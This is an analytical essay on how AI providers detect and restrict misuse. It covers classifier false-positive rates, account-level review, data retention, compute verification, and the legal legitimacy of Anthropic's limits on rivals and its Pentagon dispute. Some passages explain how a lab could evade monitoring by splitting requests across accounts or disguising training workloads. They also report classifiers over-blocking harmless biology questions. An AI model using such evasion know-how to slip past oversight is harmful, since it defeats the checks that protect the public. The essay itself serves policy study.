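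On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. In Anthropic's tests, it sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a less capable model than the old classifier did. This is a large improvement for ordinary users, since Anthropic had been blocking questions about symptoms and laboratory results. But readers can't tell from this figure how many of the requests still being redirected are false positives, or whether the new classifier misses more of the dangerous requests than the old one.

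In August, Anthropic described the figure as a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same figure as a reduction in how often the safeguards flag harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description leaves out professional biologists, whose research questions still go to an Opus model.

The September announcement also says that the cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before. Part of this drop comes from a looser rule, which now allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities but not to develop ways to exploit them. The change is probably good for people who defend software, but it would reduce the number of blocks even if the classifier had not improved.

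Neither announcement gives an error rate for the classifier that covers AI research. Anthropic charges for blocked requests in this category, which suggests that it measures few false alarms. A published rate would be more useful to the university, particularly if it covered people who train models rather than all users.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even when a detector is very accurate, most of its flags can be wrong if the requests it looks for are rare. Suppose that a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are restricted, and that its detector catches 90% of the restricted requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The detector flags 90 restricted requests and about 1,000 others, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

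The general formula is:

share correct = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of all requests that are restricted, d is the share of restricted requests that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags. The table keeps p at 0.01% and d at 90%.

| False-alarm rate | Restricted requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
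|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Catching all 100 restricted requests at the original false-alarm rate would raise the share of correct flags only from 8% to 9%. To raise it much further, the provider has to reduce false alarms among the other 999,900 requests. Measuring very low false-alarm rates requires very large tests. At a rate of 0.001%, a test with 100,000 harmless requests would produce about one false alarm.

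Anthropic originally estimated that its AI-research limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million. If 90 of those 300 were truly restricted, 30% of the flags would be correct, and if 250 were, 83% would be. Outsiders can't choose between these figures because they don't know how common restricted requests are.

How much precision a provider needs depends on what it does with a flag. When only 8% of flags are correct, sending the request to a slightly weaker model might be acceptable, but closing the account would not be, because the provider would be wrong about eleven times for each time it was right. A single flag of this quality also falls far short of the "high probability" that counts as knowledge in US export law, though it might still justify asking the customer a question.

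The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees which requests are restricted. The university's pipeline request is a correct flag under a rule about topics but a false alarm under a rule about purpose. If universities and other permitted researchers sent 60 of the 90 restricted requests that the detector caught, only 30 of the 1,090 flags, or less than 3%, would involve a forbidden purpose. Making the detector better at recognising pipelines would not separate those 30 from the other 60.

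### Judging accounts instead of requests

A provider can often do better by looking at everything an account has done. Suppose that the million requests come from 10,000 accounts, each of which sends 100. Two of the accounts belong to rival laboratories, and each sends 50 of the restricted requests. With the same detector, each laboratory gets about 45 flags. An honest account gets 0.1 on average, so most have none. If false alarms fall at random, the chance that even one honest account reaches five flags is less than one in a thousand. A provider that investigates accounts with at least five flags would find both laboratories and almost certainly nobody else.

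In practice, false alarms concentrate in certain accounts. The student who adapts code for thousands of chips will set off the detector repeatedly, for the same reason each time. Suppose 20 honest accounts do similar work and the detector flags 10% of their requests. Nearly all of these accounts would reach the threshold of five flags, and only about 9% of the accounts under investigation would belong to laboratories. Raising the threshold to 25 flags would clear the students and still catch both laboratories. But it would not clear the university if its project needed as much help with pipelines as the laboratories did.

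For the university, the provider would have to examine the content of the requests, not just count flags. Over several months, a laboratory's requests might include error reports from thousands of chips and comparisons with competitors' products, while the university's might include questions about a small cluster and drafts of a paper. Any one of these could be misleading, but a customer would find it hard to keep up a false story through hundreds of requests and still get useful help.

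A laboratory could avoid this kind of review by splitting its 50 restricted requests among 25 accounts. Each account would send two, and none would reach five flags. The provider would have to link the accounts through their payment details, the timing of their requests or the code they share. Anthropic's reports on distillation show that a provider can sometimes do this with thousands of accounts, though outsiders can't tell how many it has missed.

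### Keeping records and keeping secrets

Reviewing an account requires keeping its history. In June Anthropic changed its policy for Fable to let it retain customers' data, which it said it needed to detect misuse. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that some large companies responded by limiting which models their staff could use and for what. They were worried about confidential information, even though Anthropic and OpenAI say that by default they do not train models on data from certain enterprise customers.

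Retention matters most for the requests that companies most want to keep secret. Nvidia designs AI chips, and accelerator design is one of Anthropic's published examples of restricted work. A record of an engineer's questions about an unreleased chip could help a provider apply the rule, but a leak could reveal the design. A rival laboratory has a further reason to object, because its competitor would hold the record.

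Anthropic's proposed solution is a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the data in cloud infrastructure it controls, and automated safeguards scan for misuse. By default, the customer, not Anthropic, does any human review. In September the company said it would introduce the system in phases, beginning later in the autumn. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

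This arrangement seems well suited to a bank that wants to catch employees misusing its account, because the bank and Anthropic want the same thing. It would work badly for the rival laboratory, whose staff would be reviewing evidence against their own employer. Anthropic could address this by keeping the final decision in suspicious cases, but it would then have to see some of the data.

With zero retention, a classifier can still stop a request when it arrives. But if the provider learns in December that a customer was a front for someone else, it can't read what the customer asked in July. Keeping records for a short time, or keeping only flagged requests, would be a compromise, but the provider would still lose much of the ordinary history that might have cleared an innocent account.

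### Evidence from what the customer builds

A finished product may reveal its purpose, but it rarely shows who helped build it. Anthropic now adds an invisible watermark to text from its newest models, which lets a detection tool estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a passage. If a developer published its training data, the watermark might reveal that Claude had written some of it, but not who had asked for the text or why, because the watermark contains no information about the user.

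A cloud company can observe the work earlier, while the customer's model is in training. It can try to identify a computing job from measurements such as how heavily the chips are used and how much data passes between them, a method called workload classification. In a large training run, many chips constantly exchange updates to the same model. Serving a chatbot usually requires less data to pass between chips, because separate groups of chips can answer different users.

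Researchers have shown that the basic idea is reasonable. In 2022 a group at MIT published monitoring logs from a computing cluster, labelled with the type of neural network in each job, and invited others to find better ways to classify the jobs. But the users of that cluster had no reason to disguise their work. A laboratory trying to avoid a rule could split its training run into pieces or add useless traffic. Some honest work is also hard to classify, because a model being trained by reinforcement learning spends much of its time producing answers, as a chatbot does.

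In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer the number of operations as the main trigger because it is clearer and more consistent than measurements of memory use or of the connections between chips, which they recommend for secondary checks or investigations. This seems right for a rule about large training runs, though neither kind of measurement would reveal a run's purpose.

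Other methods would let customers prove facts about a computation without revealing their code or data. The strongest is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A laboratory might use one to prove that its training run stayed below 10^25 operations. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues at the University of Waterloo used one to prove, in just under 15 minutes, that a language model with 13 billion parameters had calculated an output correctly, without revealing the model's weights. A frontier training run involves an enormous number of larger calculations, so proving a whole run this way is not yet practical.

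Yonadav Shavit proposed a cheaper method in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights during training, and the developer would keep a log of how it trained the model. An inspector could repeat small parts of the run and check whether the results matched the records. Researchers have tested related checks on small models. The full scheme would also need chips that save the records reliably, and a place where an inspector could repeat the work without stealing the model.

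Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global system for pausing large training runs. It would combine chips that enforce a limit on operations, hardware that restricts which models can run, a register of chips, identity checks, and audits of computing logs. The researchers acknowledge that not all of this is ready to use, particularly the changes to hardware. The tamper-proof limits exist only as a design. Cloud companies already keep usage records and can check identities, so those parts need agreement more than new technology.

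These methods could help honest customers more than investigators. The university could prove to Anthropic that its training run was small without revealing an unpublished experiment, and this proof would be better evidence than a cloud bill. But like the bill, the proof would not rule out a larger run elsewhere unless there was also a reliable register of chips.

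## Legitimacy: who may decide, on what grounds and with what appeal

Better evidence about customers would not settle who has the right to act on it. Suppose Anthropic could prove that the university in Canada wanted a pretraining pipeline for a study and that the laboratory in California wanted one for a competing model. The laboratory could still object to a competitor deciding what it may build.

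Five tests help in judging such a decision, whoever makes it:

- **Authority:** a contract, statute or constitution gives the rule-maker the power to make this rule.
- **Reason:** the people under the rule could recognise its purpose as a good one, even if they disagree about its importance. The laboratory might accept "this could cause an accident" but not "this could cost us sales".
- **Proportion:** the harm that the rule prevents outweighs its overreach.
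- **Equal treatment:** the rule-maker treats similar cases alike, including its own.
- **Notice and appeal:** the people affected learn of the decision and its grounds, and someone other than the original decision-maker can correct a mistake.

A state should have to meet a higher standard than a company, because a customer can usually go to another company but can't escape the law as easily. The difference narrows when a company has no close competitors.

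### A company's freedom to refuse

A private company has a strong claim to decide who may use its models. Contract law lets it turn away customers for any reason except a few forbidden ones, such as race. It also has a good moral claim to refuse to help with dangerous plans, since a supplier that knows what a customer is planning shares some responsibility for the result. Legislatures are slow, and the provider often sees a new kind of misuse first.

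Makers of synthetic DNA set a useful precedent. In 2009 several of the largest formed a consortium and agreed to check their customers and screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens, although US law did not require it. Few people think they overstepped their role. But a DNA company doesn't usually compete with the customers it turns away, whereas Anthropic turns away laboratories that compete with it and uses its own models for the work it won't help them with.

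### The conflict of interest

Howard was targeting this double standard when he proposed that the leading laboratory should let everyone but itself use its best model for frontier work. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, made a broader argument about power when he told a House committee in 2023 that open AI helps universities, non-profits and policymakers to counterbalance large companies. Hugging Face makes money from open models, so he has an interest too, but the risk of concentrated power is still real.

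Anthropic's defenders can reply that a conflict of interest doesn't make a reason false. Anthropic can supervise its own researchers but not a rival's, and Howard's proposal would also give the best tool for AI research to every other developer, including the most careless. These are fair points, and they explain why a provider might distrust its rivals, but not why the provider should be the judge. A US federal judge who owns shares in one of the parties has to withdraw from the case, however honest the judge is, because nobody else can tell whether the shares influenced the verdict.

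Anthropic has to keep some role in enforcing the limits, because the classifier runs on its servers. But it could let an outside body define "frontier development" and hear complaints. It could also exempt any rival whose safeguards passed an independent audit, though it does not seem to have offered this. Offering such an exemption would be good evidence that safety was the real reason for the limits, because it could reduce Anthropic's lead.

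### Refusing to deal with rivals

US competition law gives the laboratory little help. In *Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised a company's right to choose its trading partners, as long as it is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. The main exception is a 1985 case in which the Court upheld a verdict against a ski company in Aspen, Colorado. The company had ended a profitable joint lift ticket with a smaller rival and refused to sell tickets to that rival even at full price. But in *Trinko* (2004), the Court described the Aspen case as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

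The Federal Trade Commission's suit against Facebook over its policy of denying competing apps access to its programming interfaces is closer to Anthropic's situation. In 2021 a federal judge found the general policy lawful, though using it against particular apps might not have been. Anthropic's limits are arguably milder, since the laboratory may still use Claude for its accounts and emails. The laboratory would also have to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power or was close to getting it, which would be difficult while OpenAI and Google sell comparable models.

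The law is much stricter about agreements between competitors. If the leading companies agreed to refuse rivals' requests, the laboratory could accuse them of a boycott, and safety might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court would not consider whether competition itself was harmful. A joint block would work far better than one company's, but because it is also far more likely to be illegal, the companies would probably need a statute to authorise it.

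In the European Union, a company's refusal to supply a rival is unlawful only if the company is dominant. In older cases, the rival usually had to show as well that it could not do without the product. The EU's Court of Justice relaxed this requirement in February 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to let an energy company's app for charging electric cars run on Android Auto. The Court ruled that when a dominant company has built a platform for outside developers to use, refusing a developer access can be an abuse even if the developer could survive without it.

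Claude's API is open to outside developers, so this ruling could matter if Anthropic became dominant. Anthropic could then try to justify its limits, since the Court accepted that a platform's security can be a good reason for a refusal. But Anthropic wants to protect the public from what the customer might build, and a court might accept that reason less readily.

### The Pentagon and the supply-chain label

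In early 2026 Anthropic refused certain uses of Claude to a much more powerful customer, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department had been using Claude under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These terms were end-use controls that a company had placed on a state. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) explains that they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used its model.

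In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

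Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Formal designations followed under two procurement laws. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department argued that it could not depend on a company that might build its own moral and political judgements into future versions of Claude. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says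 a critical supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. This concern is serious because elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights, and soldiers need to know whether their software will work.

Two courts reached opposite results within a month. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

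| Issue | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A statute on Defense Department procurement | A broader 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Whether Anthropic fits the legal definition | No | Yes; a bad motive is not necessary |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | The government had to give it first | The government could give it afterwards |
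| Narrower measures | The measures went far beyond the claimed risk | The secretary could make a "clean break" |

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts also drew different conclusions from the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the department acted only when negotiations failed. Lin pointed out that the contract restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling Anthropic a risk.

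The timing fits both explanations, because Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised the government in the same public statement. The breadth of the response is better evidence, because a contract dispute explains why the Defense Department would stop using Claude but not why agencies with no role in national security had to stop too. The D.C. Circuit did not have to explain those wider orders, because it was reviewing only the exclusion from the department's supply chain.

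The courts also disagreed about the technical risk. Lin found that Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department tests each new version before deploying it. The appeals court answered that the department will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. Both points seem right. A risk from future versions is a reason to look for another supplier, but it hardly explains why the department could not give notice first.

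The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning all commerce with Anthropic. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the lawyers also told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought Congress had meant the law for deceptive and subversive acts, not for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words support a different reading.

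On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

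### A principle for both disputes

Critics could accuse Anthropic of wanting to refuse other people's projects without suffering when they refuse its products. One principle would cover both disputes by letting anyone openly decline to take part in a particular use, but not punish the other side in unrelated matters. Under it, the Defense Department may replace Claude with another model, but it may not stop a contractor from using Claude for payroll. Anthropic may refuse to help the laboratory with its pipeline, but it should not cut off the accounts department or secretly give the laboratory worse code.

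The principle permits both of Anthropic's refusals, but the military one is more convincing. Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million by keeping its military restrictions, and it had no plans to wage autonomous warfare itself. Its limits on rivals need more outside scrutiny because they may protect its revenue and because Anthropic continues to do the restricted research itself.

Whether the government has other suppliers also matters. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, so the company's refusal is hard to describe as a veto over military operations. If only one company could supply a model that the country needed for its defence, a refusal would come much closer to a veto. The state would then have a stronger case for compelling supply, preferably under a statute that provided for payment and judicial review.

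By the same reasoning, limits on a rival laboratory's access are easiest to justify to that laboratory when it can get similar help elsewhere, but then the limits achieve very little.

### Free speech: weights, outputs and research

The First Amendment protects speech only from the government, so the laboratory could invoke it against a state that restricted AI research but not against Anthropic, a private company.

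The closest precedents come from export controls on encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, 2–1. It found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion, without firm deadlines or adequate court review. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

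Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department required a licence to export this kind of code in electronic form, but not to export a printed book chapter containing it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government may still regulate what code does, and that national security can sometimes outweigh the interest in publishing it.

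Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these precedents to AI and conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. This seems a sensible reading of *Junger*, since people can learn an idea by reading source code but hardly by reading billions of numbers. They also read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, the form that computers run, but the panel expressly left that question open. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study might therefore still have an argument for First Amendment protection.

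The case for First Amendment protection is stronger for outputs. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create, though the model itself has no speech rights. A ban on every use of a hosted model would stop people from using it to write essays as well as to attack computers, so it would be harder to defend than a ban on help with one dangerous task. Working code for a training pipeline falls somewhere in between, because it can both express an idea and carry out a task.

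Research has the strongest protection, particularly at universities. Mark and Scher considered a system for classifying AI research, modelled on the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons. They conclude that a court would treat it as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication. The government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The government would probably find the test harder to meet for a training method whose dangers depend on what others do with it.

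A rule against helping with frontier development is less severe than a ban on publication. The university would lose the help of the best model, but it could still do the study by other means and publish the results. Mark and Scher also expect courts to accept a licensing system for releasing models if it has proper procedures. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required that the censor decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that a court promptly review the decision. An AI licensing office that could postpone its answers indefinitely would have the same weakness the *Bernstein* panel found in the encryption rules.

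### Export decisions in court

People who challenge a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside an arbitrary decision. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from that law. A company can still argue that the Commerce Department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but generally not that it made an unreasonable choice. In 2022, for example, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Entity List designation of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the department had listed over alleged forced labour.

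A company can also appeal within BIS, where the under secretary who runs the bureau makes the final decision. Such an appeal would have been of little use to Anthropic in June, because the letter came from Lutnick, the under secretary's superior.

The law behind the Pentagon's designation includes procedural safeguards, but judges may be reluctant to question the government's account of a security risk. The D.C. Circuit explains that the head of the agency must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The company must normally get notice and a chance to respond, and it can ask the appeals court to review the result. But in April the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic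 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two judges asked at the May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

Judges have reason to be cautious because they lack military expertise and would not bear the blame for a failed operation. But a right of appeal has little value if the court accepts whatever the agency says about the facts. According to Gibson Dunn (2026), 149 former judges argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that the ordinary principles of judicial review have no national-security exception.

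### Delegated power and nationality

An agency also needs authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect a clear statute before an agency makes a decision of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system for AI models would need new legislation, and worry that normal rule-making is too slow for the technology. Congress could set the purpose and limits in the statute and let an agency update the technical thresholds. The disputed legal basis of the June order shows the risk of relying on a statute that Congress wrote for other purposes.

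US states usually need a very strong reason to discriminate against lawful foreign residents, but since 1976 the Supreme Court has allowed Congress and the president considerable latitude because they are responsible for immigration and foreign policy. That same year, the Court struck down a Civil Service Commission rule that barred most non-citizens from federal jobs, because the commission could not justify it by foreign-policy aims that were not its responsibility. BIS would be in a better position, since national security is its responsibility. The university in Canada would have almost no constitutional claim, because foreigners outside the United States generally can't invoke these rights.

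A nationality rule can therefore be lawful and still fail to treat people equally. An Indian engineer and an American engineer at the same company may do the same work, under the same supervision, for the same purpose. The record of deemed-export licences suggests that nationality alone is a poor guide to which of them is a risk. Nationality rules also lead some employers to exclude people whom the law never restricted. A government has a reasonable excuse for using nationality for a few days if it has nothing better, but a much weaker one after a year, when it could have assessed organisations or individuals instead.

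### Three designs compared

A government or company could restrict AI research through a secret letter to one firm, a published rule with licences, or a company policy with independent appeal.

| Test | Secret letter to one firm | Published rule with licences | Company policy with independent appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Often doubtful, and hard for outsiders to check | Strong if Congress has authorised the rule | Strong, but only over the company's own service |
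| Reason | Users may never learn it | Open to public comment | Public, but mixed with a commercial motive |
| Proportion | Outsiders can't judge it | Can exempt small projects, though thresholds go out of date | Can vary by request and customer |
| Equal treatment | Competitors with similar models stay free | The same criteria apply to every developer | Poor if the company exempts itself |
| Notice and appeal | Little notice and mostly internal appeal | Advance notice, with appeal if the statute provides it | Notice with each refusal, and an outside reviewer |

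The published rule does best overall, provided that the statute gives people a real right of appeal. It also gives developers some protection from government pressure. RUSI warns that without common standards, each company must negotiate with the government alone, and one that has just received a supply-chain label would find it hard to refuse. HSF Kramer adds that company-specific letters make the rules more volatile. A published rule would not remove these problems, since an agency could still favour some applicants, but a rejected applicant could check its treatment against the rule.

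Company policies are the most flexible. A company can give outsiders binding power over particular cases, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts. A similar body for AI research could examine the laboratory's plans in confidence, which the laboratory would never let Anthropic do. It could clear the university within days. But the company would still write the policy and could change it if the body kept ruling against it.

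Secrecy and speed have advantages. Publishing detailed criteria helps evaders stay just outside them, and a government that explains its evidence may expose an informant. Advance notice of a ban would give a hostile user time to finish the work. If a model had a flaw that let criminals attack hospitals, it would be unreasonable to wait two months for public comments. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that real urgency can justify giving notice after the event, as when the government freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it.

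The government can usually give its reasons while keeping its evidence secret. After a presidential order made Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, sell wind farms near a US Navy site, the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it, but not to see classified material. An AI developer could have the same right, and a judge could examine the classified evidence in private.

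Emergency letters could also expire after a fixed period. BIS can already issue a temporary denial order, which cuts off a company's export privileges without a prior hearing to prevent an imminent violation. The first order lasts at most 180 days, and BIS publishes it. A 30-day limit would suit frontier models better, since a new model can be out of date within a few months, but it would not have affected the June order, which lasted only 18 days. A duty to give Anthropic written reasons within two or three days would have made more difference.
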